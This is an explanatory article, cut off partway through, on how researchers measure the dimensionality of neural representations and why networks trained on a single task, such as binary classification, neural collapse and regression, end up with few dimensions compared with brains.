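# Single-task training and low-dimensional representations in neural networks, compared with brains that serve many tasks

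## What does it mean for a representation to have few or many dimensions?

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from layers of simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it. When the network receives a photograph, each layer produces a pattern of activity, with one number per unit. Neurons in an animal's visual system respond to the same photograph with a pattern of firing. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience call both patterns representations and study them with the same geometric tools. They compare, among other things, the number of dimensions, which is roughly the number of independent ways the pattern changes as the input changes.

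A popular hypothesis holds that a single-task network, meaning one trained on one kind of image to produce one kind of output, should use many fewer dimensions than a brain. Such a network might take chest X-rays and output whether the lungs show pneumonia. The patient's build and the make of the scanner have no bearing on the answer, so training should keep the few features that matter and remove the rest. A brain has to use the same light on the retina to recognise a face, read its mood, reach for a cup and avoid tripping on the stairs, and a feature that is useless for one of these tasks may be needed for another. Neuroscientists have often reported that brains do use many more dimensions. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) suggests that low-dimensional representations may suit specific, constrained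 tasks, while high-dimensional ones support an open-ended set of them.

The hypothesis is hard to test because its terms are ambiguous. "One task" can mean assigning a single yes-or-no label, as with the X-rays, or sorting photographs into a thousand categories, which is far more demanding. "Dimensionality" can refer to at least three different quantities, and their values for the same data can differ, sometimes greatly. A claim that one system has more dimensions than another therefore means little without a definition of dimensionality.

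### Points, principal components and the eigenspectrum

All three measures start by treating activity as a point in a space with one axis per unit, where the position along each axis is that unit's activity. Each image produces one point, so 10,000 images shown to a layer with 1,000 units give a cloud of 10,000 points in a space with 1,000 axes. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call this the standard geometric view of a neural population. It works the same way for neurons and artificial units.

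A cloud of points can vary along far fewer directions than there are axes. If all 1,000 units rise and fall in perfect step, for example, the points lie along a single line. Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how the cloud spreads. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary the most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. The eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, form the eigenspectrum.

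Suppose three units each have a variance of 1. If they are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 3, 0 and 0, and the cloud of points is a line. If they vary independently, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1, and the cloud is a ball. The total variance is 3 in both cases, but it lies along one direction in the first and is spread equally over three in the second.

### Effective dimensionality

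How many dimensions does a given spectrum amount to? The obvious answer is to count the eigenvalues above zero. That count (the rank of the matrix) has a practical defect: a direction with almost no variance adds a full 1 to it, the same as a direction that dominates the cloud. Most researchers therefore use a softer count, the effective dimensionality, also called the participation ratio. For eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on up to λₙ, it is

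D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

The formula gives 9/9 = 1 for the line, with eigenvalues (3, 0, 0), and 9/3 = 3 for the ball, with eigenvalues (1, 1, 1). For a cigar-shaped cloud with eigenvalues (8, 1, 1), it gives 100/66, or about 1.5. The cigar has rank 3, like the ball, but four fifths of its variance lies along one direction, so the formula gives less weight to the other two. If D is 20, the 20 largest components typically hold 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, according to a rule of thumb that Chun and colleagues take from earlier work.

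A weakness of effective dimensionality is that it can change even when the network's computation does not. Multiplying the activity of one unit in the ball example by about 2.8 raises its variance from 1 to 8, which turns the ball into the cigar and lowers the effective dimensionality from 3 to 1.5. But if the next layer divides its weight on that unit by the same factor, the network computes exactly what it did before. Elmoznino and Bonner point out that normalisation steps inside a network can rescale variances in this way, and they advise comparing effective dimensionality only between networks of similar architecture. The measure also depends on how researchers treat position in convolutional networks, where each feature detector repeats at many positions across the image. Elmoznino and Bonner average each detector's activity over all positions before computing effective dimensionality,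 so their figure reflects the variety of features. Keeping the positions separate gives a different number because it also includes how activity varies across space.

Real spectra rarely look like any of the three toy cases. They often fall off smoothly, with no clear boundary between large and small eigenvalues. A power law is a useful description of such a spectrum. The variance of the nth component is then proportional to 1/n^α, which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. A smaller α means that the variance declines more slowly and so is spread over more dimensions.

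When the variances follow a power law, the exponent α determines whether D keeps growing as components are added. With α = 2, the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first component holds 61 per cent of the total variance, and D is about 2.5 for both 1,000 and 10,000 components, because the later components add very little variance. With α = 1, the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and D is about 34 for 1,000 components and 58 for 10,000. D keeps growing in this case because the sum of the variances grows slowly without limit, while the sum of their squares levels off near 1.64.

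When the spectrum falls slowly, the effective dimensionality D of the representation therefore depends on the number of components, which depends on how many units and images the researcher had. This is a good reason to report the exponent α alongside D, or in place of it. The rule of thumb about variance also fails here, since the top 34 of the 1,000 components hold only 55 per cent of the variance.

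Small samples make matters worse even when the true value is finite. A cloud of 50 points cannot show more than 49 dimensions. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for how the usual calculation goes wrong when a study samples only some of the possible stimuli and some of the neurons:

1/D(measured) ≈ 1/stimuli + 1/neurons + 1/D(true)

The rule has the same form as the law for electrical resistors in parallel, so the smallest of the three numbers affects the result most. A population with 50 true dimensions, sampled with 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, would have an estimated dimensionality of about 29. With 2,000 stimuli and 1,000 neurons, the estimate would be about 47. The estimate is always too low, and the error is larger for representations with more dimensions. This complicates comparisons between a fully observed artificial network and a brain in which electrodes reach a few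 hundred cells.

Noise, by contrast, raises the measured dimension. Neurons respond somewhat differently each time the same image is shown, and if this variability is independent across neurons, it adds a little variance in every direction. If the responses lie on a line, with eigenvalues (3, 0, 0), adding noise with variance 1 along each axis changes the eigenvalues to (4, 1, 1). D rises from 1 to 2, though the neurons carry no new information about the image. The same noise flattens the tail of a power-law spectrum, so a researcher who fits a line through the tail will underestimate α.

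Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for both sampling bias and noise. It omits the terms in the sums that pair a stimulus or a neuron with itself, since these cause the sampling bias. It also multiplies responses from one showing of the images by responses from another, so that noise which is independent between showings averages out. On artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50, the estimator recovered that value across a wide range of sample sizes. On recordings from mouse, monkey and human visual cortex, where the true dimensionality is unknown, its estimate stayed nearly constant as the team discarded data, while the uncorrected estimate drifted.

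Some researchers measure how quickly D grows as they add data, instead of reporting a single value, and treat the growth rate as a property of the brain area. *Structure is in the zoom* (Amin, 2026) gives reason to doubt that interpretation. It reports three growth exponents from one recording of 11,311 neurons in the primary visual cortex of a mouse: 0.25 when stimuli were added at random, 0.30 when directions of movement were added in order, and 0.35 when neighbouring neurons were added. Random subsets of the same sizes would give nearly the same 0.25 and 0.35. Only adding directions in order gave an exponent far above the one expected from random subsets. Older uncorrected figures, especially for brains, are probably best read as describing the population and the experiment together.

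### Intrinsic dimension

Effective dimensionality describes how a cloud of points spreads along straight directions. If the cloud is curved, the number of directions it spreads along may be very different from the number of quantities that vary.

The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the representations lie, whatever its shape. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even when rolled up, because two numbers still locate any dot on it. A tangled piece of string has an intrinsic dimension of one.

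Effective dimensionality can exceed intrinsic dimension by any amount. Suppose a set of images differs only in the angle of one object, which is photographed through a full turn. If two units respond as the cosine and sine of that angle, their activity traces a circle in a plane, and the effective dimensionality is 2. The study *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* uses such a ring as an illustration, and notes that bending it out of its plane raises the effective dimensionality. The ring bends much further if we add a second pair of units that goes through two cycles per turn, a third pair that goes through three, and so on up to fifty. Over a full turn, all 100 units have the same variance and no two of them correlate, so the 100 eigenvalues are equal and the effective dimensionality is exactly 100. The intrinsic dimension is still 1, because the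 angle determines the activity of every unit.

Effective dimensionality can also be lower than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point. If five units each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, their activity forms a long, thin cloud with an effective dimensionality of about 1.2, but locating a point in the cloud still takes five numbers.

Measuring intrinsic dimension requires a method that ignores the overall shape and looks at small neighbourhoods. The one that most studies of neural networks use, directly or in a variant, comes from Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*. It rests on how quickly a ball around a point fills up as it grows. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a plane it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2 to the power d. So the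 distances to successive neighbours reveal d. Levina and Bickel treat the neighbours as randomly scattered with a roughly constant density near the point, and ask which d makes the observed distances most likely. If T₁ is the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, T₂ the distance to the next, and so on up to the kth, the answer is

d = (k − 1) / (log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁))

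The procedure then averages this over all the points. Suppose a point's 20 nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, the pattern typical of a line. The formula gives 1.08. If the distances grow as the square roots of those numbers, as they would on a plane, every logarithm halves and the estimate doubles to 2.16. Both estimates are slightly above the true dimensions, 1 and 2, but the excess shrinks as k grows. A popular variant, TwoNN, uses only the two nearest neighbours (k = 2).

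The method does well on easy cases. Levina and Bickel estimated 2.1 dimensions for 1,000 points on a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet curled up in three-dimensional space. They estimated 4.3 for 698 pictures of an artificial face, each 64 by 64 pixels. Only the lighting and two angles of the head varied between the pictures, but they considered about 4 reasonable because a flat picture of a turning head loses part of the solid shape.

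The estimate depends on the scale at which it is made. Points scattered slightly around a line look one-dimensional at large scales, but at scales close to the size of the scatter they appear to have more dimensions. In simulations with strongly correlated units, Levina and Bickel found that 100 points looked like a line, whereas 2,000 points filled the space around it, because more data brought neighbouring points closer together and the method began to measure the noise. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, varied the neighbourhood size for image representations from many vision networks and found that the estimated dimension fell steadily as the neighbourhoods grew. Two studies that use different neighbourhood sizes may therefore report different dimensions for the same network, even if neither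 made a mistake.

Estimating the intrinsic dimension of a finite dataset requires an assumption about how sharply the underlying surface may bend. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) notes that a sufficiently contorted curve can pass through every point of any dataset, so without such an assumption every dataset would have an intrinsic dimension of 1.

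Noise inflates the estimate, often badly, because at the smallest distances there may be little to measure except noise. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy artificial data, and that on recordings from monkey primary visual cortex it gave a much larger number than their own noise-corrected local estimate. Small samples make the estimate too low, because the number of points needed to fill a region of space grows exponentially with the dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that this underestimation grows drastically as the true dimension rises towards the sizes common in current networks.

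Schulte and Rügamer's more damaging conclusion is that estimates of intrinsic dimension do not track the true dimension even in relative terms. Nearly every layer in common use has a limit on how much it can stretch the distance between two points. A map with such a limit cannot turn a curve into a surface, or a surface into a solid, so the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet studies have repeatedly found estimates that rise through the early layers and fall through the later ones, a pattern that a constant bias could not produce. The estimates instead resemble the entropy of the eigenspectrum, which measures how widely variance spreads over straight directions and is closely related to effective dimensionality.

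The winding curve shows how this could happen. If we sample it at 100 random angles, the average gap between neighbours is 3.6 degrees, and the fastest pair of units goes through half a cycle over that gap. Most points are then about equally far from one another, so the ratios of distances are close to 1 and the formula returns a number well above the true dimension of 1. Only much denser sampling would show that the points lie on a curve. So when a study reports that the "intrinsic dimension" of a layer went up or down, the safer reading is that the spread of the points changed at the scale of the sample. That is still worth knowing, but it doesn't measure how many variables the layer encodes.

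### Shattering dimensionality

The third measure, unlike the first two, directly addresses how many tasks a representation can serve. It is the number of different yes-or-no questions that a very simple device, a linear readout, could answer from the activity. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the units' activities and compares it with a threshold. Geometrically, it cuts the space in two with a flat plane.

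*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with shapes that are either red or blue and either circles or triangles. These four conditions can be split into two equal groups in three ways. One split is by colour, another is by shape, and the third puts the red circle with the blue triangle and the blue circle with the red triangle. Logicians call the third split exclusive-or, because one group contains the shapes that are red or triangles, but not both.

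Let one unit report colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and another report shape (+1 for a circle, −1 for a triangle). The four conditions sit at the corners of a flat square:

| Condition | Colour unit | Shape unit | Colour × shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Red triangle | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Blue triangle | −1 | −1 | +1 |

With only the first two units, one straight cut separates red from blue and another separates circles from triangles, but no straight cut separates the two exclusive-or groups. These groups occupy opposite corners of the square, so they share the same midpoint. Any weighted sum therefore has the same average over both groups and cannot be above the threshold for all of one and below it for all of the other. Adding a third unit that responds to the product of colour and shape, as in the last column, lifts two opposite corners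 off the page and pushes the other two below it. A cut along the page then separates the exclusive-or groups, so all three splits are possible. Neuroscientists say that a neuron that responds to combinations of variables has mixed selectivity. The product unit is an example, and it adds a dimension because its response is more than a sum of separate responses to colour and to shape.

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines shattering dimensionality as the accuracy of a linear readout averaged over all such balanced splits, so despite its name it is not a count of axes. If a readout classifies colour and shape perfectly but is at chance on exclusive-or, the flat square scores (100 + 100 + 50)/3, or about 83 per cent. The layout with the third unit scores 100 per cent.

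Extra dimensions can make a readout generalise less well, as the same four conditions show. Suppose a readout learns to tell red from blue using only circles. On the flat square it also works on triangles, because the step from blue to red points in the same direction for both shapes. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract when a readout learned under some conditions carries over to others like this. If the third unit is as strong as the other two, the readout drops to chance on triangles, because the best cut for circles relies on the third unit, whose response to colour reverses for triangles. But if the third unit is half as strong, the colour readout still gets the triangles right, and a cut for exclusive-or still exists. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a surprisingly wide range of such distorted squares combine both advantages. A representation can therefore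 be both orderly and flexible, at least when there are few conditions and little noise.

The example also shows that this measure is only loosely related to effective dimensionality. With the third unit at full strength, the effective dimensionality is 3. At half strength it is about 2.5, and at a tenth of full strength it is 2.02, barely more than the flat square's 2. Yet without noise, all three splits are separable at each of these strengths.

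The number of ways to split conditions into two equal groups climbs steeply with the number of conditions. There are 70 ways to pick four conditions from eight, but this counts each split twice, once for each group, so there are 35 splits. With sixteen conditions there are 6,435. In the experiment of Bernardi and colleagues, monkeys saw four images under two sets of rules, which makes eight conditions. Only three of the 35 splits corresponded to variables the experimenters had named: the set of rules in force, whether a reward would follow, and whether the correct action was to release a button or keep holding it. The other 32 are arbitrary groupings that played no part in the task. A network that has to produce one yes-or-no label for eight conditions needs only one split to be separable, and its training does not reward making the other 34 separable.

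Noise nearly always lowers the score. It spreads each point into a cloud, and where clouds overlap, accuracy falls towards 50 per cent. The faint third unit in the example would be lost first, so a low score can mean either a flat layout or a weak signal in a layout that is not flat. Having few repeats of each condition can raise or lower the score. A readout that weights hundreds of neurons based on a handful of trials can fit chance features of those trials, and its accuracy will be misleadingly high if it is tested on them again. Fascianelli and colleagues avoided this by testing on trials that were not used for fitting, but a readout fitted to too few trials will then be less accurate than the representation would allow. They also had to build many of their population patterns by combining responses that different neurons gave on different trials of the same condition, which discards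 any fluctuations the neurons shared on a single trial.

The choice of conditions matters as much as the data. Any eight points fit inside a flat space of seven dimensions, however large the space around them. If they don't fit in a smaller one, all 35 splits into two groups of four are separable when there is no noise. A perfect score on eight conditions is therefore compatible with a representation of seven dimensions or seven thousand.

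## Why would training on one task leave a network with few features?

A network can perform one task even if its layers have many dimensions. A linear readout can give zero weight to every irrelevant feature, so a layer with a thousand dimensions can support a yes-or-no diagnosis as well as a layer with one. If training leaves only a few dimensions, the reason must be how training changes the weights, which set how strongly each unit influences the next.

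### Ten features and one label

The process is easiest to follow in a linear network, where every unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the equations of learning for such networks. Suppose a network receives ten features, x₁ to x₁₀, which vary independently with a variance of 1. It has 1,000 hidden units (units between input and output) and one output, and the label it has to predict is x₁. Let wⱼ be the list of 1,000 weights that carry feature j into the hidden layer, and let r be the list of 1,000 readout weights. The effect of feature j on the output is r·wⱼ, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. A network that predicts the label perfectly has r·w₁ = 1 and r·wⱼ = 0 for the other nine features.

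Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges all the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For squared error, the nudges to the hidden layer are proportional to

(1 − r·w₁) r for w₁, and −(r·wⱼ) r for each of the other nine

If all the weights start small, every product r·wⱼ is close to zero. The nudge to w₁ is then almost exactly r, so w₁ grows in the direction of r. Likewise, r grows in the direction of w₁, and the growth accelerates until their product approaches 1. The other nine lists have almost no effect on the output that needs correcting, so they receive almost no nudge and stay about as small as they started.

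Suppose each list starts with a length of 0.03, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. After training, w₁ has a length of about 1, so x₁ contributes a variance of about 1 to the hidden layer, while each other feature contributes at most 0.0009. The effective dimensionality D falls from nearly 10 to about 1.02. The hidden layer is then almost rank one, so its 1,000 units rise and fall nearly together. The other features are still present, but training has amplified the relevant one so much that they are negligible by comparison.

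Removing them altogether takes something more, usually weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Training to reduce the error offsets this shrinkage for w₁, which stays near its full length, but not for the other nine lists, which shrink to zero.

An independent second label, equal to x₂, adds a dimension. One direction of activity can carry only one number, so training amplifies w₂ along a second direction and D ends just above 2. A third label equal to x₁ + x₂ doesn't add another dimension, because its readout can be the sum of the other two readouts. All three labels tend to rise with x₁ + x₂, so the hidden layer amplifies that sum more than the difference x₁ − x₂. This makes the variance less evenly spread, and D falls slightly, to about 1.9. Saxe and colleagues' general rule is that the trained network uses one hidden dimension for each independent pattern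 of correlation between inputs and outputs, provided it has enough hidden units.

The hidden layer ends up with one dimension no matter how many features are relevant to the single label. If the label were the sum of all ten features, that dimension would represent the sum.

### Learning one dimension at a time

Saxe and colleagues also found that the time a network takes to learn each pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. With the three labels above, the network learns the sum x₁ + x₂ about 1.7 times as fast as the difference. Training therefore passes through solutions of increasing rank, with a plateau before each new dimension. Researchers call this tendency to find simpler solutions first a simplicity bias.

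More recent theory extends the idea beyond linear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give a single explanation for the bias towards simple solutions in fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks, where "simple" means needing few hidden units, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied deep networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. They proved that when such a network leaves its initial plateau by the best route, the strongest component of the weights in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times as large as any other. That factor is only 2 in layer 16, so the result guarantees some bias towards low rank, but not one as extreme as in the linear example.

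The rank-one approximation can also fail after the first step of gradient descent. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that in a wide two-layer network, the first step changes the hidden weights along approximately one direction, but the second step does not.

### Neural collapse

Classification networks show an extreme form of the same effect when training continues long after they have stopped making errors on the training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three architectural families on seven image datasets. These ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and each class had the same number of images. As training went on, four things happened together in the last layer before the output:

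- The activity for every image in a class converged on the average for that class.
- The class averages moved to equal distances from the overall average and spread as far apart from one another as possible.
- The readout weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest average.

They named this state neural collapse. Its geometry fixes the number of dimensions. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, is −1/(C−1). For two classes the cosine is −1, so the averages are opposite points on a line. For three it is −1/2, which gives an equilateral triangle in a plane, and for four the averages form a tetrahedron. In general they occupy C − 1 dimensions, because their differences from the overall average sum to zero, so the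 position of the last one follows from the others. The variance is equal in all these directions, so D is exactly C − 1. A network trained to make a yes-or-no diagnosis ends with 1 dimension, and one trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet ends with 999.

The other two measures give quite different results for a fully collapsed ImageNet network. Its intrinsic dimension is 0, because its representations are 1,000 isolated points. If each category counts as one condition, its shattering dimensionality is perfect, because a linear readout can separate any 500 categories from the other 500. But no readout could distinguish two training images of the same category.

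A network could in principle separate a thousand classes in two dimensions instead of 999. If the class averages lay evenly around a circle, a straight line could separate each of them from all the others. On a circle of radius 1, however, neighbouring averages would be only 0.006 apart, compared with 1.41 in the collapsed arrangement. Training favours the wider spacing because the usual loss (the measure of error that training reduces) keeps falling as the score for the correct class rises further above the other scores.

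*Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews a simplified model in which training can freely adjust the last layer's activity. Replacing the activity for each image with the average for its class never raises the loss in this model, so variation within a class brings no benefit. If the activity is limited in size, the loss is lowest when the classes are equally spaced. This explains why collapse to one equally spaced point per class is the best arrangement, but the model leaves out the earlier layers, so it can't show whether a real network can reach that arrangement. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) cites later work that modeled several layers at once and found that solutions of even lower rank can exist when there are more than two classes.

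### Networks that predict numbers

Many networks predict quantities instead of categories, a task called regression. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar collapse on six datasets. When a network had n numbers to predict, the activity of its last hidden layer settled into n dimensions. The representations fell along a line in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, and on a plane in one that predicted a driver's speed and steering angle. Unlike in classification, the points stay spread out within the line or plane, since different ages need different outputs.

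Andriopoulos and colleagues saw no collapse without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it. This fits the ten-feature example, in which the irrelevant features remain unless something shrinks them.

The number of outputs sets only an upper limit on the number of dimensions, as Rangamani and Unal showed with redundant outputs. They trained a network to predict four timings of the same computation on a graphics chip. The timings were so strongly correlated that they amounted to one quantity, and the collapsed layers had about one dimension. In another test, ten outputs that depended on only two underlying quantities gave about two dimensions. The redundant outputs in both tests are nonlinear versions of the third label in the linear example. The collapse also extended to several layers below the last one.

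Rangamani and Unal take this as evidence that collapsed networks have learned the real structure of the problem. But Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, found that collapsed networks made larger errors on new data than uncollapsed ones on five simulated-robot tasks. The last-layer activity of the collapsed networks typically had fewer dimensions than their targets. For one running robot, the six torques the network had to predict had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 5.3, but the last-layer activity of one collapsed network had a dimension of only 3.6.

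The strength of weight decay probably explains much of the disagreement. In the linear example, decay of strength λ reduces r·w₁ from 1 to 1 − λ and eliminates any pattern weaker than λ. Dong and colleagues derive a similar threshold for regression. Weak decay removes only the surplus dimensions, but strong decay also removes those that the targets need. Rangamani and Unal likewise found that too much decay raised the error. Dong and colleagues' evidence is correlational, however, because decay may also affect a network in other ways.

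### What counts as one task

These results make "one task" a poor guide to how many dimensions to expect. The structure of the output is a better one:

| What the network has to output | Dimensions of a collapsed last layer |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia, yes or no | 1 |
| One of 1,000 photograph categories | 999 |
| A person's age | 1 |
| A car's speed and steering angle | 2 |
| Four timings of the same computation | 1 |
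| Ten weighted sums of the same two quantities | 2 |

Training on ImageNet classification leaves a network's representation with about 500 times as many dimensions as training on ten separate predictions does, even though most people would count ImageNet as one task and the predictions as ten.

The format of the output also affects the number of dimensions. In the example of red and blue circles and triangles from the discussion of shattering dimensionality, a network could report colour and shape as two separate numbers, each +1 or −1. The regression rule then predicts two dimensions, with the four kinds of object at the corners of a square. If the network instead assigns each object to one of four classes, such as "red circle", neural collapse predicts a tetrahedron, which has three dimensions. The two outputs contain the same information, but only the tetrahedron allows a linear readout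 of exclusive-or.

### Rich and lazy learning

Low-rank hidden layers depend on small starting weights. Suppose every list of weights in the ten-feature network starts with a length of 10 instead of 0.03. Adding a vector of length 0.1 to w₁, in the direction of r, now changes r·w₁ by 10 × 0.1 = 1, so changing the weights by a few per cent is enough to fit the label. The network makes the same predictions on the training data as the one with small starting weights, but its representation barely changes during training. All ten features keep nearly the same strength in the hidden layer, and D stays near 10.

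Rich learning reshapes a network's hidden features to fit the task, while lazy learning leaves them mostly unchanged and mainly adjusts the readout. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) illustrates the difference with a small nonlinear network that learns exclusive-or. With small initial weights, the hidden units' weights came to point towards the four types of input. With large initial weights, they kept pointing in arbitrary directions, and the network learned faster, mainly by adjusting its readout. The hidden layer already expanded the inputs randomly and nonlinearly into many dimensions, which lets the readout recover most labels with little change to the hidden layer.

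The relative size of the weights in different layers matters as well as their overall size. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the case in which one layer of a linear network starts with larger weights than the other. The layer with large weights stayed general-purpose (lazy learning), while the layer with small weights adapted to the task (rich learning).

Rich learning does not always remove irrelevant information. In *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) call representations "exclusive" if they keep only what the task requires. Besides weight decay, they attribute such representations to random variation during training and to certain combinations of loss and saturating units (units whose output levels off at an extreme). This compression is fragile. In one network that sorted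 inputs into two categories, it disappeared when the researchers replaced the training algorithm RMSprop with plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each weight update from a small random batch of examples.

The choice of training algorithm has become more important with the spread of Muon, which developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each update so that all its independent directions have about the same strength. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version learns all patterns at once and at the same speed, which removes the simplicity bias.

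The test network had seven input sources, seven output channels and a shared layer in between. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to convert each number into a particular output, whatever the source and channel. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. Stochastic gradient descent and the simplified Muon both learned those 14 perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent also got the other 35 right, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the true dimension of the problem. The simplified Muon failed on most of the untrained pairings, and its shared layer had a much higher rank. So the task and the training accuracy don't determine how many dimensions a network ends up with.

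### When fewer features help

The most direct benefit of dropping irrelevant features is that a readout needs fewer examples. Suppose we fit a linear readout by least squares to 30 examples with noisy labels. If the readout uses all ten features in the linear example, it fits some of the noise through the nine irrelevant ones. Its expected squared error on new examples exceeds the unavoidable minimum by about 53 per cent of the noise variance. If it uses only the relevant feature, the excess is about 4 per cent. A readout using all ten features would need nearly 300 examples to match that.

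Consistent with this account, Dong and colleagues found that when data were scarce or the targets were noisy, trained networks had the lowest error on new data if their features had about as many dimensions as the targets. The error rose with more or fewer dimensions. With plenty of clean data, the error kept falling as dimensions were added. The argument for discarding features is therefore strongest for small or noisy datasets.

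In Dominé and colleagues' linear networks, noise in the input does equal damage after rich and lazy learning, because the damage depends only on the network's overall input-output function, which is the same in both cases. Noise in the weights does more damage after lazy learning. For a pattern of strength s, this damage grows with √(4s² + λ²), where λ is here the imbalance between the layers' starting weights. With s = 1, the square root is 2 for balanced layers and about 10 for an imbalance of 10.

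### When discarding features hurts

A network learns which features matter from its training data alone, and those data may be misleading. Suppose most of the pneumonia patients in a set of X-rays came from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a mark on the image. The mark predicts the label and is easier to detect than an infection. A network that amplifies the mark and drops the signs of disease will do well in training and fail at another hospital. Features like this mark are often called shortcuts.

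In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen tested which features networks learn to represent, using artificial images in which they controlled shape, colour and texture. When only one of these predicted the label, training made it easier to read from the network's upper layers and made the others harder, but not impossible, to read. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, which was easier to read before training. In some layers, shape became harder to read than in an untrained network. In another experiment, on binary strings, an easy feature sometimes displaced a harder one that predicted the label more reliably.

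Simplicity bias can help or hurt, depending on which feature is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that revealed the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent learned the digit first and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

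More data can also change which feature a network relies on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves half a bit of uncertainty about each label, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves a tenth of a bit. The true rule gives the shorter combined description only when there are more than 2,250 examples. Marty and colleagues found that the features real networks used on a partly synthetic benchmark changed in the same way as the amount of data grew. However, more data from the same hospital would not help if the scanner's mark predicted the label as well as the disease did.

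### New images and earlier layers

Neural collapse describes a network's activity on its training images, and activity on new images may not follow the same pattern. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, did not collapse on its test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on new ones. Activity in the last layer can therefore span C − 1 dimensions for training images and more for new ones.

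The original definition also covers only the last layer. Rangamani and Unal found collapse in several layers near the output, but earlier layers kept more dimensions. A network may also add dimensions before it removes them. If the label is the exclusive-or of colour and shape, an early layer can add the third dimension that makes the label linearly readable, and a later layer can reduce the representation to one dimension. Farrell and colleagues describe the same sequence in recurrent networks, which process an input over several time steps. When the inputs had few dimensions, the activity first spread into more dimensions and, in some cases, contracted in later steps.

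## What has been measured in networks trained on one kind of image for one task?

Theory makes a definite prediction about the last layer of a single-task network and a much vaguer one about earlier layers. Researchers have tested both mainly with nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension. These estimates are better read as measures of spread than as counts of variables.

### A rise and then a fall

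Ansuini, Laio and colleagues made the first systematic survey in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019). They took 14 convolutional networks (AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets) already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of the seven largest categories, they passed 500 photographs through every network and used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the activity in successive layers. The estimate rose through the early layers, reached a peak or plateau, and then fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet networks, it peaked between 100 and 120, about 20 to 40 per cent of the way through.

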